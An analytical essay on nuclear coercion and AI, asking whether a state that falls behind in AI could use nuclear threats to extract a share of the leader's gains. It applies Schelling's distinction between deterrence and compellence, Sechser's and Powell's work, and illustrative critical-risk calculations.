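# Nuclear Threats and the Demand for a Share of AI Gains: Compellence versus Deterrence

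## Two kinds of nuclear threat, and what a share of AI gains means

Governments use nuclear weapons mainly to threaten, and strategists classify nuclear threats by whether they are meant to keep a rival from acting or to make it act. This distinction would matter if one state, the leader, moved far ahead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and grew rich and powerful from it while a nuclear-armed rival, the laggard, fell behind. The laggard could probably keep the leader from attacking it, but it is much less clear whether the laggard could also make the leader hand over part of the gains.

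Suppose the laggard's government sends the leader two messages, "do not attack us" and "give us a tenth of what your AI earns", and backs both with the same missiles. The first is deterrence, a threat meant to keep another state from doing something it has not yet done. The second is compellence, a threat meant to make another state do something, or stop or undo something it is already doing. The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no ready word for the more active kind of threat. He contrasted a threat "intended to make an adversary do something" with one "intended to keep him from starting something", and he thought compellence was harder to achieve, largely because of who has to move first.

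Many demands are hard to classify as deterrence or compellence from their wording alone. "Stop training that model" asks the leader only to refrain, as a deterrent threat does. But if the training is already under way, the leader has to change course, and Schelling thought such demands had some of the character of compellence. The political scientist Sechser (2011) offers a firmer test in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, defining a compellent threat as an explicit demand that another state alter the status quo in some material way, backed by a threat of military force. A nuclear compellent threat is one in which that force is a nuclear weapon, whether the threatener says so openly or only hints at it.

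A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out, and it varies with what is at stake. Schelling's rough rule was that everyone believes a country will fight for its own territory, while a country has to work to convince others that it would fight over anything abroad. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. By this rule, "do not attack us" is about as credible as a threat can be, and a threat to fight for a tenth of another country's income is among the least credible.

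Every threat implies an assurance, which is a promise to spare the target if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who expects to live if he stops. When the laggard threatens to retaliate against an attack, each year without war confirms the assurance. But a leader that pays the laggard a tenth of its AI gains has to trust that the laggard won't demand a fifth next year.

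Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, usually because some of the missiles are on submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. With it, the laggard can still threaten the leader after everything else about its position has worsened. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that opposing military strengths may cancel each other, but one side's power to hurt does not usually shrink because the other side can hurt it back. A country could fall years behind in AI without losing any of its ability to destroy the leader's cities, so long as its nuclear forces survive. Strategists disagree about whether AI will make those forces too vulnerable to survive.

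Schelling also wrote that coercion can work only if giving in would hurt the victim less than the threatened punishment. Losing a tenth of AI income would hurt far less than losing several cities, so the demand easily meets this condition. The laggard's difficulty is mainly in convincing the leader that it would carry out the threat, rather than in making the threat large enough. A leader with its own nuclear weapons would probably retaliate in kind, and the laggard would have destroyed itself over money.

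### What the laggard could ask for

Most writing on how countries might share the gains from AI is about global welfare and equality. *Sharing the AI Windfall* instead treats sharing as a trade, in which the United States would offer other countries benefits in return for commitments on safety or for not challenging its lead. The essay draws on "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a coalition whose members regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits to make up for the burden. A laggard that relies on a nuclear threat offers only a promise not to use its weapons in return for a share.

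The goods are the same in either case, however, and the essay lists many. How much a threat could achieve with each one depends on whether the leader hands it over once or must keep providing it, and on whether the laggard could simply take it.

| Share | What the leader would hand over | Once, or again and again? | Could the laggard seize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A lump sum, a percentage of AI profits, or a stake in an AI investment fund | A lump sum once; a percentage every year | No, apart from assets already within its reach |
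| Computing power | Chips, or remote use of data centres | Chips once, with replacements as they age; remote use day by day | Some chips, by smuggling or capture; remote use, no |
| AI models | A copy of the model, or access over the internet | A copy once, though it dates; access day by day | A copy, by theft; continued access, no |
| Other technology | Medicines, power grids, clean energy, missile defences | Mostly once, with upkeep | Designs, by espionage; the skill to build from them, less easily |
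| Space resources | Solar power, or helium-3 from the Moon | A recognised claim once; deliveries again and again | Only with rockets and equipment of its own |
| Seats and vetoes | A place on testing or ethics bodies, or a vote on which systems the leader builds and uses | At every decision | No |

Schelling explained why force does poorly in the last column: "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." AI income requires a great deal of collaboration. Engineers keep the systems running, customers pay for them and power stations supply the electricity, so an army that captured a data centre would have the chips but no revenue. Schelling wrote that the United States could likewise destroy a large part of Russia, but had virtually no prospect of conquering it and using its economy unless it threatened disaster and the Russians complied. A laggard that wants the leader's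 AI income has to demand it and depends on the leader to comply.

Things that are easy to copy are the exception, because the laggard can take them without military force. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models for this purpose. China has thus obtained a share of the leader's capability without threatening anyone. The leader can also resist without a confrontation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that better safeguards against distillation are part of the reason the Chinese developer Z.AI is late with its next flagship model. Nuclear weapons play at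 most a background role, by making the leader more reluctant to punish theft with force.

Whether a share changes hands once or repeatedly matters because a nuclear crisis is short. Schelling listed "payment of tribute over an extended period" among the kinds of compliance that take time. He argued that in such cases the threatener needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else a threat it can repeat. The tenth is this kind of tribute because it falls due every year, and each year the leader can reconsider whether the laggard would go to war over it.

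With AI models, the form of the share matters a lot. The leader cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once it hands them over, but it can reduce or end access over the internet at any moment. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could supply models one to three generations old, filter their answers, monitor their use, slow them down or limit how many copies run at once. The essay proposes these as safeguards for a willing giver, but an unwilling one could use them to agree to "access to your models" and deliver little. To prevent this, the laggard would have to specify and inspect every one of these settings, and be ready to threaten nuclear war over violations as minor as slowed service.

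The essay also separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the receiver. Unmonitored use of the best models is power-sharing, and so is a seat with real influence over decisions. Money usually counts as a benefit, though the essay grants that a very lucrative payment the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power. The leader has most reason to refuse the shares that would best protect the laggard against later cheating, because those shares strengthen the laggard permanently. The shares the leader could concede at little loss to itself are usually ones it could later withdraw. A veto has the same weakness because it works only while the leader obeys it, and if the leader builds a system over the laggard's objection, the laggard is back to making threats.

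A threat over the same share can also be deterrent at one time and compellent at another, because Schelling's distinction depends on a baseline, the existing state of affairs that a demand seeks to preserve or change. For example, Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres outside China, where they could use advanced American chips without importing them. The Business Times reported that a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 imposes licensing requirements meant to restrict this access. If Beijing had threatened force in October to keep the access, the threat would have been deterrent under Sechser's rules, which do not treat a policy as a change until it is in effect. The same threat in December would be compellent.

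The two governments may not see it that way. Sechser cites the political scientists Lebow and Stein, who argue that American threats over Taiwan in the 1950s, which Washington regarded as deterrent, were compellent from China's point of view because they pressed Beijing to accept the division of its country. Sechser uses the material state of affairs as his baseline so that the classification does not depend on whose claim is rightful.

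If deterrence is easier than compellence, a laggard does better defending a share it already holds than demanding one it lacks. A recognised claim to part of the Moon would be hard to extract, but once the laggard had equipment there, it could use threats to keep others away. Some items on the essay's list require no transfer, such as an American guarantee not to engage in certain surveillance or trade practices. If the leader has not yet begun the practice, a threat meant to prevent it is deterrent, like "do not attack us" and unlike the demand for a tenth.

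### Who leads in AI at the end of 2026

The United States leads in AI, and China is second. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that American developers built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In an April evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The measured gap depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat leading American models at front-end coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, found it significantly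 below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The gap could widen again as fast as it closed. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times. China's position also depends partly on American inputs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they owe to smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources, which the United States could try to cut off.

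These estimates measure the lag between countries' models, whereas the laggard would be demanding a share of the gains from AI. A country that runs this spring's models in the autumn can still grow rich on them, so a lag of seven or eight months would not by itself lead one nuclear power to ask another for a tenth of its AI income. That would take a longer lag, or a short one that somehow left the leader with most of the income and power. The laggard could then use its nuclear weapons to destroy the leader's data centres, but not to transfer the income from them to itself. Which of these demands, if any, could a nuclear threat enforce?

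## Why demanding a share is harder than deterring an attack

Several analysts expect nuclear deterrence to survive a wide gap in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with enormous advantages from artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. A disarming first strike would be unreliable, because nobody could test one under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its warheads. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain that arsenals will stay safe. They think that if the United States lost the race but its arsenal survived, it could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against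 an invasion of its own territory, but probably not against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

If a nuclear threat would not stop a rival from expanding in a disputed sea, it is unlikely to extract a tenth of the rival's AI income. The low stakes are one reason. Another is that the laggard would have to do more to make such a threat work than to deter an attack, and the leader would have to do more to comply.

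### What changes when the leader has to act

Schelling used two cars to illustrate who has to act first. If one driver has parked across the road, he only has to wait while the other decides whether to crash. To make the parked driver move, the other must drive so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving just enough time for the parked car to get out of the way. A laggard that tells the leader not to attack is like the parked driver and can wait. If it demands a tenth of the leader's AI income, it has to act first, like the moving driver, because the leader keeps the money if nothing happens.

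Governments often get around this difficulty by starting the punishment and continuing it until the other side gives in. This works only if they can bear the harm to themselves for as long as it lasts, which is possible with a blockade but not with a nuclear strike. Schelling observed that threatening to throw a large bomb works badly, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air. In October 1962 President Kennedy put warships around Cuba, so that the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would risk a collision. The laggard would need to do something similar, perhaps using ships to hold up chip deliveries, and the pressure would then come mostly from its navy rather than its nuclear weapons.

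Schelling thought the ideal compellent action would be one that the threatener could not call back and that stopped by itself as soon as the target complied, but he found it hard to think of an international event that fitted. Automation is unlikely to make a demand for a share fit either. Goldstein and Salib describe automated "dead hand" systems, which would launch a country's missiles unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Such a system suits deterrence because an attack is a distinct event that destroys things and kills people, but no sensor can detect that the leader has underpaid. If the laggard set its missiles to launch at midnight on 31 December unless the year's tenth had arrived, a dispute over the accounts could start a nuclear war. The leader would probably doubt that any government had built such a system.

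Setting a deadline is difficult. "Do not attack us" needs none, because the laggard is happy to wait indefinitely. Schelling thought a compellent demand did need one, since the target could otherwise keep promising to comply tomorrow, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible. Sechser is less strict, noting that governments rarely state a deadline because they want to keep their options open, and he treats its usefulness as something to test. Almost any deadline for handing over a tenth of AI income would be awkward, because companies know what they have earned only after the year closes, and the government then has to tax it, probably under a new law that some of them would fight. Schelling also warned that persuading one official is not enough to coerce a government, because compliance may require a different faction to gain the upper hand. A nuclear crisis is unlikely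 to last long enough for that to happen.

One old solution was to take hostages. When British aircraft bombed the villages of Arab tribes to stop their raids, the terms included a fine and hostages, partly so that the British could enforce the agreement later without bombing again. The modern equivalent might be for the leader to deposit several years' payments in advance in a bank that the laggard controls, but a leader willing to do that would already have given in to the demand.

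An attack is also easy to recognise, whereas "a tenth of your AI income" needs a definition. If a bank replaces half its clerks with AI and its profits rise, the two sides could disagree about whether the increase counts. A leader that honestly tried to comply might pay what it considered a tenth, only for the laggard to consider it a twentieth. Schelling distinguished demands for deeds from demands for results, such as a father's demand that his son get better grades, and pointed out that people can argue about results. Taking missiles out of Cuba was a deed that American aircraft could photograph.

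The laggard also has to decide how much to demand. Sechser illustrates this with Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted as many concessions as he could get, but the more he demanded, the greater the risk that the Finns would fight. They did fight. Finland eventually ceded more territory than Stalin had originally demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Stalin's government survived the war, but a laggard that demanded too much of a nuclear-armed leader might not.

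Complying with a demand is also humiliating. Deterrence causes less humiliation because nobody can be sure that a deterred state has given way. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO kept it out of Western Europe, but it could hardly pretend that it had already planned to remove its missiles from Cuba. Secretary of State Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Taiwan's government, but could not let itself be forced to abandon it. Similarly, a leader might give the laggard a tenth of its AI income as aid, yet refuse to pay the same amount once the laggard had threatened the leader's cities.

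Schelling suggested keeping demands private or vague, so that the target could comply without seeming to. This works better for demands for restraint than demands for money. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the possibility that China might threaten to sabotage an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. The United States could slow down and cite safety concerns. A yearly payment would be harder to disguise because it would have to appear in a budget, although a government that already shared AI benefits with dozens of countries could perhaps add one more.

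The leader also has reason to fear that the laggard would demand more after being paid. Sechser cites the political scientist Barry Posen, who argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation, while giving in to a deterrent one does not. A payment would give the laggard more money to spend on its missiles, whereas a leader that refrains from attacking hands over nothing that would strengthen the laggard's next threat. Schelling saw the same problem in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was making the demand and might have had "afterthoughts about antiaircraft batteries" once the Soviet missiles had left Cuba.

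Finally, retaliation follows naturally from an attack because the two countries are already at war. A missed payment is linked to the destruction of a city only by the laggard's announcement that it will answer one with the other. Schelling called the link between a threat and the demand behind it connectedness. He wrote that if the Soviet Union wanted an American airline to stop flying to Berlin, it could harass the airline's planes in the Berlin air corridor, and the airline would understand what would end the harassment. If it harassed them over the Pacific instead, the airline might wonder what else Moscow wanted.

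The laggard could tie its threat more closely to its demand by targeting the data centres that produce the income. But destroying them would destroy all of that income, including the tenth it wants. Schelling recalled a similar problem in the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, where a pirate captain threatens to kill a captive who knows where the money is hidden, until his mate points out that the captive couldn't tell him if he were dead.

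### Seizing the share, or punishing cheaply

While Schelling's asymmetries concern the form of a threat, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) focus on the weapons behind it. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, they argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the object in dispute, or if it can carry out the threat without much harm to itself. They think nuclear weapons give a challenger neither ability.

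*Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book, explains that the ability to seize something makes it easier to obtain by threat, because a target that expects to lose it anyway may hand it over to avoid a fight. Land suits this kind of bargaining because it stays where it is and an army can hold it against the wishes of the people who live there. Nuclear weapons contribute little even when the demand is for land, because they can destroy the defending troops but may also ruin the disputed territory.

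Few of the gains from AI can be seized the way land can. Software comes closest, and a leader that expected a model to be stolen within a year might well prefer to sell access to it now. But the laggard's warheads would play no part in that bargain, and the laggard might lack the chips to make much use of a stolen model, a problem Delaney raises about China. The laggard can attract skilled engineers with higher salaries, but it could hardly capture them in useful numbers and make them do good research. It cannot seize income at all, because producing income requires collaboration that force cannot supply.

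The laggard's prospects are worse under the other condition. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect that a state would face economic sanctions and isolation if it launched a nuclear attack to extract a concession. Other countries would join forces against it, and some would build their own nuclear weapons. A state would face these consequences even if its target had no nuclear weapons. The leader has them, so the laggard would also risk retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear threats, summarises the sceptics' view that such threats may lack credibility unless the enemy has launched a major attack on the threatening state's own territory.

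The laggard might look for a less drastic punishment than attacking a city. Delaney lists what a rival might do to an American AI project, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across much of the continental United States. Such an explosion could seem less drastic because it might kill few people at first. But the leader might still answer with nuclear weapons, and the pulse would wreck the power grid and data centres on which the laggard's share depended.

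Cyberattacks would do the laggard itself much less harm. As with theft, nuclear weapons could help indirectly by making the leader reluctant to hit back hard. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, mention a similar effect with conventional forces, which a state may use more freely if its nuclear weapons deter the opponent from using its own. This may be the arsenal's most useful role for a laggard that wants a share. But the leader would still weigh the loss of the tenth against the damage from hacking, not against the loss of its cities.

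### Who is changing the status quo?

A laggard that understood all this would try to present its demand as a defence of something. "Pay us" is plainly compellent, but "do not claim the asteroids" and "do not exclude us from the AI authority" are worded as deterrence. A government could have much the same aim in making any of these demands. Sechser's test is whether the target would have to change the material state of affairs, and it settles many such cases. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other to drop their claims. Sechser excludes these warnings from his list of compellent threats because the side that received one could comply by doing nothing.

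The status quo is harder to establish for a country's share of the world economy than for control of an islet. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers how a leader might come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Long before that point, the leader and a laggard could disagree about what the status quo had been. Suppose the leader produces 30 units a year and the laggard 20, or 40 percent of their combined output. If the leader grows to 300 while the laggard stays at 20, the laggard's share falls to about 6 percent. To restore the old shares, the leader would have to hand over 108 units every year. The laggard could say that it only wanted to keep its former position, and the leader could reply that the laggard still had everything it ever had. The demand is compellent by Sechser's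 test, since the leader would have to start transferring output.

The table applies the test to five demands, with help from Schelling where the leader is already doing what the laggard objects to.

| Demand | Kind of threat | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay us a tenth of your AI income every year." | Compellent | The leader does not pay now and would have to start. |
| "Do not claim the asteroids." | Deterrent until the leader starts mining, then compellent | Whether the leader's machines are already at work. A claim that exists only on paper changes nothing material. |
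| "Do not exclude us from the AI authority." | Deterrent if the laggard has a seat, compellent if it has none | Whether the leader would be keeping a member or admitting one. |
| "Do not switch on your next system without our consent." | Deterrent for one system, partly compellent as a standing rule | Whether the baseline is the set of systems now running or the leader's practice of adding to them. |
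| "Accept that the data centre we seized from you is ours." | Deterrent | The laggard has already changed the facts, and the leader can comply by doing nothing. |

The demand about the AI authority is the easiest to misread. If no such body exists yet, "do not set one up without us" is deterrent, because the leader can comply by doing nothing. Once the authority is running without the laggard, the demand is compellent, however politely it is worded, because the leader would have to amend the authority's rules and give up some of its own votes.

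The demand for consent resembles a case from the Korean War. In 1950 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call his warning compellent because Washington had already approved the crossing, but Sechser does not, because American troops had not yet crossed. By Sechser's reasoning, a threat made after an AI system was finished but before it was used would still be deterrent. But a leader in AI that released new systems every few months would experience a requirement for consent as an order to change its behaviour, and Schelling would have agreed that the demand was partly compellent.

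The Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961 suggest that careful wording does little by itself to make a threat more credible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Western forces out of West Berlin, but he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons only if the other side used them first. Downes and Glaser still count these as compellent threats. Moscow backed its demand with nuclear tests, and it was setting in motion steps that could have left nuclear escalation as the West's best option. A laggard could copy this method by, for example, harassing the leader's satellites while promising to use nuclear weapons only if the leader used them first, but any extra credibility would come from the harassment.

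Wording does affect how easily the leader can give way. Announcing "we have decided not to mine the asteroids" is much less embarrassing than announcing "we have agreed to pay". Wording may also affect how the laggard's own citizens see the dispute. Sechser cites psychological research on loss aversion, the tendency to resist a loss more strongly than one pursues an equal gain, as a possible reason why targets resist compellence. If the laggard's citizens came to see their shrinking portion of world output as a loss, their government might take bigger risks to recover it, and the leader might believe its threats more readily. But the leader's citizens would see the tenth as theirs, so each country could think it was the one defending itself. That would make war more likely without necessarily making the leader more willing to pay.

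### When the laggard fears for its survival

Some theorists doubt that compellence is harder in itself. Schaub's *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) points out that expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, contradicts the usual view that deterrence takes less effort. Suppose the leader could gain $1 trillion by attacking the laggard, or save $1 trillion by refusing to pay it, and that a nuclear war would cost the leader $100 trillion. The leader should give way once it puts the chance that defiance would lead to war above 1 percent, whether giving way means holding off an attack or paying.

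On this view, Schelling's asymmetries matter only if they change how the leader weighs paying against refusing. The leader thinks war is less likely to follow a refusal because the laggard would have to move first and because a threat to cities is only loosely connected to a demand for revenue. Humiliation makes paying worse, and the prospect of another demand reduces what the leader gains by it. Strong enough reasons for the laggard to fight could outweigh all of these effects. Downes and Glaser likewise hold that deterrence and compellence have similar logics, and that a nuclear compellent threat can succeed when the threatener has very large interests at stake and shows that it does.

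According to Downes and Glaser, Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that nuclear weapons could provide leverage if the challenger's conventional forces were too weak for its aims, if the stakes were extremely high, or if the challenger would suffer much less than usual for using the weapons first. They consider such conditions extremely rare. But a country far behind in AI might meet the first two at once, if the leading country could easily defeat its army and its government expected to fall.

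Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States did so, and defines disempowerment as either the removal of the Communist Party from power or the end of China's status as a great power. The leading state might believe that a government would risk nuclear war to avoid being overthrown, but it has much less reason to believe this of a government that faced only the loss of great-power status.

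The appeal to survival also conflicts with the laggard's own deterrent. If Fearon is right, the laggard's missiles already protect it from invasion, however poor it becomes by comparison, so it can't easily claim that it will perish without a tenth of the leader's income. If he is wrong and the leader's AI can disable those missiles, the laggard's survival is in danger, but it no longer has much to threaten with. The argument therefore works best in the fairly narrow case where the missiles still work but the laggard has good reason to think they soon won't. The leader might also bring down the laggard's government through subversion, without invading, but the laggard would struggle to show that the leader was responsible.

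Even in those circumstances, money would be a strange demand. A tenth of the leader's AI income would not protect the laggard's missiles unless it paid for better defences in time. Halting the work that endangered the missiles would protect them, and placing inspectors in the leader's laboratories might too. The leader would have more reason to believe a nuclear threat backing either of those demands, because the laggard would be trying to preserve its ability to deter an attack.

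## How much nuclear risk a share is worth, and whether it would be kept

A government that would never start a nuclear war over a tenth of another country's income might still accept a small chance of one. Schelling built a theory of threats on this possibility in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A state whose rival can retaliate will struggle to convince anyone that it would launch missiles on purpose. But it can begin a confrontation that neither government fully controls, in which a collision at sea or a false alarm might lead to a nuclear exchange. Brinkmanship means raising this shared risk to make the other side give way first.

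Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) describes such a crisis as a series of terrible choices. At every stage, a government can quit or hold on a little longer at a slightly higher risk, hoping that its opponent quits. A government need not be reckless to hold on, because it may hate the risk and still prefer it to backing down. Powell thinks the model may apply when both sides regard some outcome as worse than giving in and the steps they take against each other make that outcome more likely.

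A demand for AI income easily meets the first of Powell's conditions, since paying is better than nuclear war, but it is less clear how it would meet the second. A dispute over money has no front line where two armies might clash by accident, so the laggard would have to create a place for such a clash, perhaps by stopping ships that carry chips. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models two states that both want an asset, but not enough to launch a nuclear first strike deliberately. In that model, the conventional forces they deploy affect both the conventional balance and the risk of nuclear war. A laggard whose navy had also fallen behind might therefore lose at sea before the nuclear risk had risen very far.

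### Calculating the critical risk

Critical risk is the highest probability of war at which a government still prefers standing firm to giving way. Suppose a government expects that if it stands firm, war will follow with probability r, and the other side will yield with probability 1 − r. The average result of standing firm is then (1 − r) times the value of the other side's yielding, plus r times the value of war. Giving way has a certain value. The two options are equally good when

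r = (value if the other side yields − value of giving way) ÷ (value if the other side yields − value of war).

Above that probability, the government should give way. Powell derives the same formula and calls the result a state's resolve. He writes it as (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the gain from prevailing, s the loss from submitting and d the loss from a nuclear disaster.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the laggard's income will be 150 without a share, 200 with one and 10 after a nuclear war. The leader's income will be 1,000 if it keeps everything, 950 if it pays and 10 after a war. The laggard's critical risk is 50 ÷ 190, or about 26 percent, and the leader's is 50 ÷ 990, or about 5 percent. The same 50 units are at stake for both, so the difference comes entirely from how much more the leader would lose in a war. If each knew the other's critical risk, the laggard would have the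 advantage.

These calculations treat every unit of income as equally valuable. Economists often use logarithmic utility instead, which means that doubling a country's income is worth the same whether the country is rich or poor. The fall to 10 then matters far more relative to the 50 in dispute, so both governments would accept less risk. The critical risks drop to about 9.6 percent for the laggard and 1.1 percent for the leader, which makes the laggard's almost nine times the leader's, up from about five times.

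The table shows what happens when the two governments' expectations change.

| What the governments expect | Laggard's critical risk | Leader's critical risk | The same with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demand for 50 | 26% | 5% | 9.6% and 1.1% |
| The leader expects six such demands in all; the laggard plans one | 26% | 30% | 9.6% and 7.7% |
| Both expect six such demands | 68% | 30% | 29% and 7.7% |
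| The laggard expects an income of 20 without a share and 200 with it | 95% | 5% | 77% and 1.1% |

A leader that expects to pay only once loses little by giving way. If its income were 10,000 instead of 1,000, it would accept a risk of only half a percent to avoid a payment of 50. But if a leader with an income of 1,000 thinks that paying once will bring five more demands, it expects giving way to leave it with 700. Its critical risk then rises to 30 percent, and the advantage shifts to the leader. Humiliation could have the same effect if the leader minded it as much as losing another 250 units. With logarithmic utility, the advantage shifts only at eight demands.

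However, this reversal in the leader's favor happens only when the leader fears more demands than the laggard plans to make. If the laggard does plan six demands, it too has more to gain, and its critical risk rises to 68 percent. A laggard that wants a single payment would therefore benefit greatly if it could credibly assure the leader that it would not demand more.

Other countries might also make the extra demands. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) notes that a government may choose a costly war over a concession if conceding would lead other states to think it unwilling to fight. A leader that paid one nuclear-armed country would have to consider what the others would demand.

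The figures depend most on the income the laggard expects without a share. If it expects 20 instead of 150, it should be willing to run a 95 percent risk of war. The share is then worth 180 to the laggard but costs the leader only 50, so the share would have to do more than transfer income. For example, it might include a veto that stopped the leader from releasing systems that would ruin the laggard's economy. Even if the share only transferred the 50, it would raise the laggard's income from 20 to 70, and the critical risk would be 83 percent. The leader could reduce the risk the laggard is willing to run by improving its prospects without a share, which wouldn't require paying anything under threat. Ordinary trade and cheap access to AI might be enough.

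### What the formula leaves out

A critical risk of 26 percent is the most the laggard would accept if it were certain to prevail. In a real crisis it wouldn't be certain, so it would accept less. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that bids more wins, but both sides run the risk at which the loser quits. In his main numerical example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because each further step adds danger and only somewhat improves its chance of winning.

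If both governments knew that the laggard's critical risk was 26 percent and the leader's was 5 percent, Powell's model would predict no crisis. The leader would know that the laggard could always hold out longer, so it would gain nothing by resisting and would concede at once. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. That could easily happen here, because the laggard does not know whether the leader expects one demand or six, and the leader does not know whether the laggard expects an income of 150 or 20.

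The two governments could not settle the matter just by talking, because a laggard that expected 150 would have an incentive to claim that it expected 20. In Fearon's model of this problem, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how bad the other would find a war. Letting the second state first make a statement that it loses nothing by making changes neither the demand nor the risk of war in the equilibria he analyses, because that state would say whatever got it the better offer, however bad it would find a war. Governments may therefore have to take actions that create a real risk of war to show how much they care.

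The side with the higher critical risk does not necessarily win. In Powell's model, a state bids less if it believes its opponent is tough, and more if it knows its opponent believes the state itself is tough. A laggard with a higher critical risk could therefore back down first because it overestimated the leader. Powell's earlier article *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) likewise found inconsistencies in several analyses that expected the most resolute state to prevail in a crisis under mutual assured destruction.

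The formula also takes the risk as given, although governments would try to control it. In Powell's simplest version, they can choose when to quit but cannot make the crisis more or less dangerous. He cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that how fast the danger grows does not affect the total risk the two sides run, because they quit sooner if it grows faster. This assumes that they know how fast it is growing, but a laggard interfering with the leader's satellites might have little idea how close it was to provoking a war. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a two-sided game of chicken that unfolds over time, which is closer to the situation of two governments deciding each day whether to continue.

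The single figure of 10 for war also assumes that any nuclear use leads to the destruction of both countries. If the laggard thought it could fire one missile and receive one in return, war might leave it with 100 and the leader with 800, and the critical risks would rise to 50 and 25 percent. Expecting a limited war would make both governments bolder, and they could be wrong about whether it would stay limited.

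Finally, leaders make the decision, and their interests can differ from their country's. Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its costs, although he sets this aside to study rational states. A ruler who expected a revolution if the economy kept falling behind might rate life without a share at close to nothing, even if the country could live comfortably on 150. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, uses a simple table of payoffs in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then punishes or accepts. Ellsberg stressed that each side's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art. He listed appearing irrational among the ways to make a threat plausible. The illustrative percentages can therefore help show which beliefs matter,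 but they can't predict who would win a crisis.

### Why a growing leader might stop paying

Suppose the leader gives in and agrees to pay the laggard a share every year. Its reasons for keeping that promise may weaken as it grows. A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon uses this idea to explain why a declining state might attack a rising one even if both fully understand each other's aims and would prefer a peaceful settlement they could enforce.

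Invented numbers can illustrate his model. Two countries divide 100 units a year, and each values the next year at nine-tenths of the present one, so all the years together are worth 1,000 units. Today each country has a 50 percent chance of winning a war. From next year the rising country will have a 70 percent chance. The winner decides how to divide the 100 units from then on, and the declining country loses 100 units if it fights.

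- If the declining country fights now, it can expect half of 1,000 minus the cost of 100, which is 400.
- If it waits a year, a war will be worth only 300 minus 100, or 200. The rising country can then offer it just enough to match that, which is 20 a year.
- Even if the rising country gives up the whole 100 in the first year to keep the peace, the declining country gets 100 now and an income stream worth 180 today. That makes 280, so it prefers to fight.

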